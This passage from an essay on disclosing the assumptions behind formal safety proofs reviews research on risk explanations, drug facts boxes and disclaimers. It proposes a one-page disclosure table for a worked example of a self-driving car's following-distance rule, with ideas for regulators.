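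In 2023 Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues, including the same three researchers, tested better explanations on 963 people. Each person imagined deciding whether to share data. Some explanations gave the odds, in text or a picture, of someone drawing a conclusion about the participant with and without the participant's data. Another showed examples of what the system might publish. For comparison, some people read a standard explanation that left out the strength of the guarantee.

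Explanations that gave the odds worked best on the study's measures of whether people understood the risk and felt able to decide. People who learned how strong the protection was were also more willing to share their data than those who read the standard explanation, and less willing when the protection was weaker. Stating the limits therefore helped people tell a strong guarantee from a weak one, which a company with a strong guarantee should welcome.

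The choices in the study were hypothetical, and ε is a single number, whereas a proof about a machine has several assumptions of different kinds, and often nobody knows how likely each is to fail. The study supports giving people the odds where engineers know them, but it doesn't show whether people would understand a condition such as "if the sensor is accurate".

### Boxes work better than disclaimers

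Medical researchers have tested whether people can understand several facts at once. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed a "drug facts box", a short table of a drug's benefits and side effects with the numbers for people who took it and people who didn't. In 2009 they published two randomised trials in which American adults received real drug advertisements. One group got them with the usual page of dense small print, and the other got a facts box instead.

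| What people got right | With small print | With facts box |
|---|---|---|
| One heartburn drug works much better than the other | 8% | 70% |
| The two heartburn drugs have similar side effects | 38% | 80% |
| The size of a cholesterol drug's benefit | 9% | 72% |

The box also helped people choose between drugs. When people imagined having heartburn and being able to get either drug free, 68% of those with the box chose the better one, compared with 31% of those without it. Of the people who saw the small print, 65% overestimated the cholesterol drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

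These effects are large, but the trials had only about 230 and 220 participants. The box's figures came from clinical trials, an advantage that a page about a proof would lack. The trials of the box mailed the material to people who had agreed to take part, so they show that people can use a box they read but don't show whether people would notice one.

Evidence on disclaimers is much less encouraging. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part.

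A clearly displayed disclaimer can still fail to correct a misleading impression. The FTC tested advertisements in which satisfied customers described their results. Some clearly displayed the words "Results not typical", and others had a stronger statement that readers were not likely to have similar results. Neither disclaimer did enough to stop people from thinking the results were representative. Both contradicted the impression the advertisements gave, but neither included the result people should expect. "Subject to assumptions" has the same defect, since it warns a car buyer that something could go wrong but doesn't mention icy roads.

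### A one-page disclosure

These findings suggest a page that replaces the small print, states its main condition in the claim, and gives numbers instead of general warnings. A page for Mobileye's following-distance rule might look like the one below. It uses the speeds and limits from earlier, with both cars travelling at 90 km/h and a required gap of 78 m, or about three seconds.

| Heading | Entry |
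|---|---|
| Claim | At 90 km/h, this car stays at least 78 m behind the car in front. In an emergency stop it will not hit that car, provided that the four conditions below hold. |
| What engineers proved | The rule for choosing the gap always leaves room to stop. A computer checked the proof for cars moving in one direction. |
| What they did not prove | That the car's sensors, brakes and software work as the proof assumes. The proof does not cover lane changes, junctions or pedestrians. |
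| Valid until | The earliest of: 12 months from the date of issue; any update to the software for sensing, driving or braking; a change of tyre type; or a crash in which one of the conditions failed. |

The conditions follow in order of doubt, with the one most likely to fail at the top.

| Condition | Who monitors it | What happens in an emergency stop if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front slows by no more than 29 km/h each second | The manufacturer, from braking data that its cars record | If it slows by 36 km/h each second, this car hits it at 28 km/h |
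| This car can slow by at least 14 km/h each second | The car, by estimating grip; the owner and garage, by checking tyres and brakes | If it manages only 11 on a slippery road, it hits the car in front at 49 km/h |
| The sensors measure the gap correctly | The car, by comparing its sensors; the garage, by yearly calibration | If they overstate the gap by 8 m, it hits the car in front at 29 km/h |
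| The car starts to brake within one second | The manufacturer, from the car's own records | If it takes a second and a half, it hits the car in front at 46 km/h |

The figures describe the worked example, not a real car, and a manufacturer would have to agree to the duties in the middle column. The table gives braking limits in km/h per second because few drivers think in metres per second squared. The first limit, 29 km/h per second, is the 8 m/s² in the original formula.

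The order of the conditions is a matter of judgment. A modern car with good tyres can brake harder than 8 m/s² on a dry road, so the first condition is doubtful on an ordinary day. A regulator who saw it at the top of the list could ask why the manufacturer doesn't assume 10 m/s² and leave another 8 m of space. A regulator told only that the car was "provably safe" would have no reason to ask that.

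Conditions can also fail together. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² and the sensors overstate the gap by 8 m, the collision happens at about 40 km/h, compared with 28 or 29 km/h if only one condition fails. A page can't list every combination, so the manufacturer should add those in which the failures share a cause. Heavy rain, for example, can weaken the brakes and make the sensors less accurate at the same time.

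An advertisement has no room for the page, but it can include a 16-word claim such as "Proved to keep a safe gap if brakes, sensors and other drivers perform within stated limits". This wording identifies the possible sources of trouble and avoids the words "blame" and "never".

Regulators could test the page before requiring it. They could show one group the slogan "provably safe", a second group the same slogan with "subject to assumptions" added, and a third group the page. They could then ask everyone whether the car could hit the one in front on an icy road. If 30% answered correctly with the slogan alone and 50% with the page, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

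### Overload, legal fears and boilerplate

Most people used the drug facts box correctly even though it was a table of numbers, which is some evidence against the objection critics could raise that a page is too much. It helped that the box replaced a page of text instead of adding one. The papers that Li and colleagues surveyed stated only about four assumptions each, which would fit on a page, but complete lists would be longer. seL4's list takes specialists some time to read, and a carmaker's would be longer still. The page should therefore show the most doubtful conditions and link to the full list, and an outside reviewer should check that the manufacturer hasn't put an awkward condition only in the full list.

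Some readers will see only the claim, but the rest of the page still helps them indirectly because journalists, insurers and consumer groups can read it. Health reporters seldom included a caveat unless the press release had one, and a reporter who has the page doesn't need to read the proof to find the caveats.

Company lawyers may object that a list of ways the car can crash would help anyone who sues, and they could advise saying nothing. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the Californian ban gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement that someone might call misleading. This is a serious problem with rules that only punish false statements.

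A duty to publish would prevent companies from keeping a proof's conditions to themselves. The Pieces settlement imposes a milder duty, which begins when the company advertises a measurement. If a similar rule applied to words such as "proved" and "verified", companies that didn't want to publish their conditions could stop using those words. Some useful information might be lost, but buyers would no longer rely on a proof whose conditions they couldn't see. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could also protect a company that listed its conditions honestly but missed one. Listing them may also help in court, because people who sue over a dangerous product often argue that its maker failed to warn them.

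Boilerplate is harder to prevent. Within a few years every company might write "assumes normal operating conditions" and name "the manufacturer" as responsible for everything. The FTC's tests of the disclaimer "Results not typical" suggest such wording would do little for readers. The best protection is to require conditions that someone could show to be false. An engineer can check whether the car in front slowed by more than 29 km/h in a second, but not whether conditions were "normal". A regulator could reject any entry that lacks a measurable limit, a named person or department, or a stated consequence.

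Expiry dates help for the same reason. If a page lapses with every relevant software update, someone has to look at the conditions again, as the EU's Code requires when one of a developer's own conditions comes about. Companies might just copy the old page and change the date. To discourage this, regulators could ask for the monitoring results since the last version, such as how many times the cars had recorded a vehicle ahead braking harder than the limit. If that had happened 40 times in a year, the manufacturer would have to explain why it was keeping the limit at 8 m/s².
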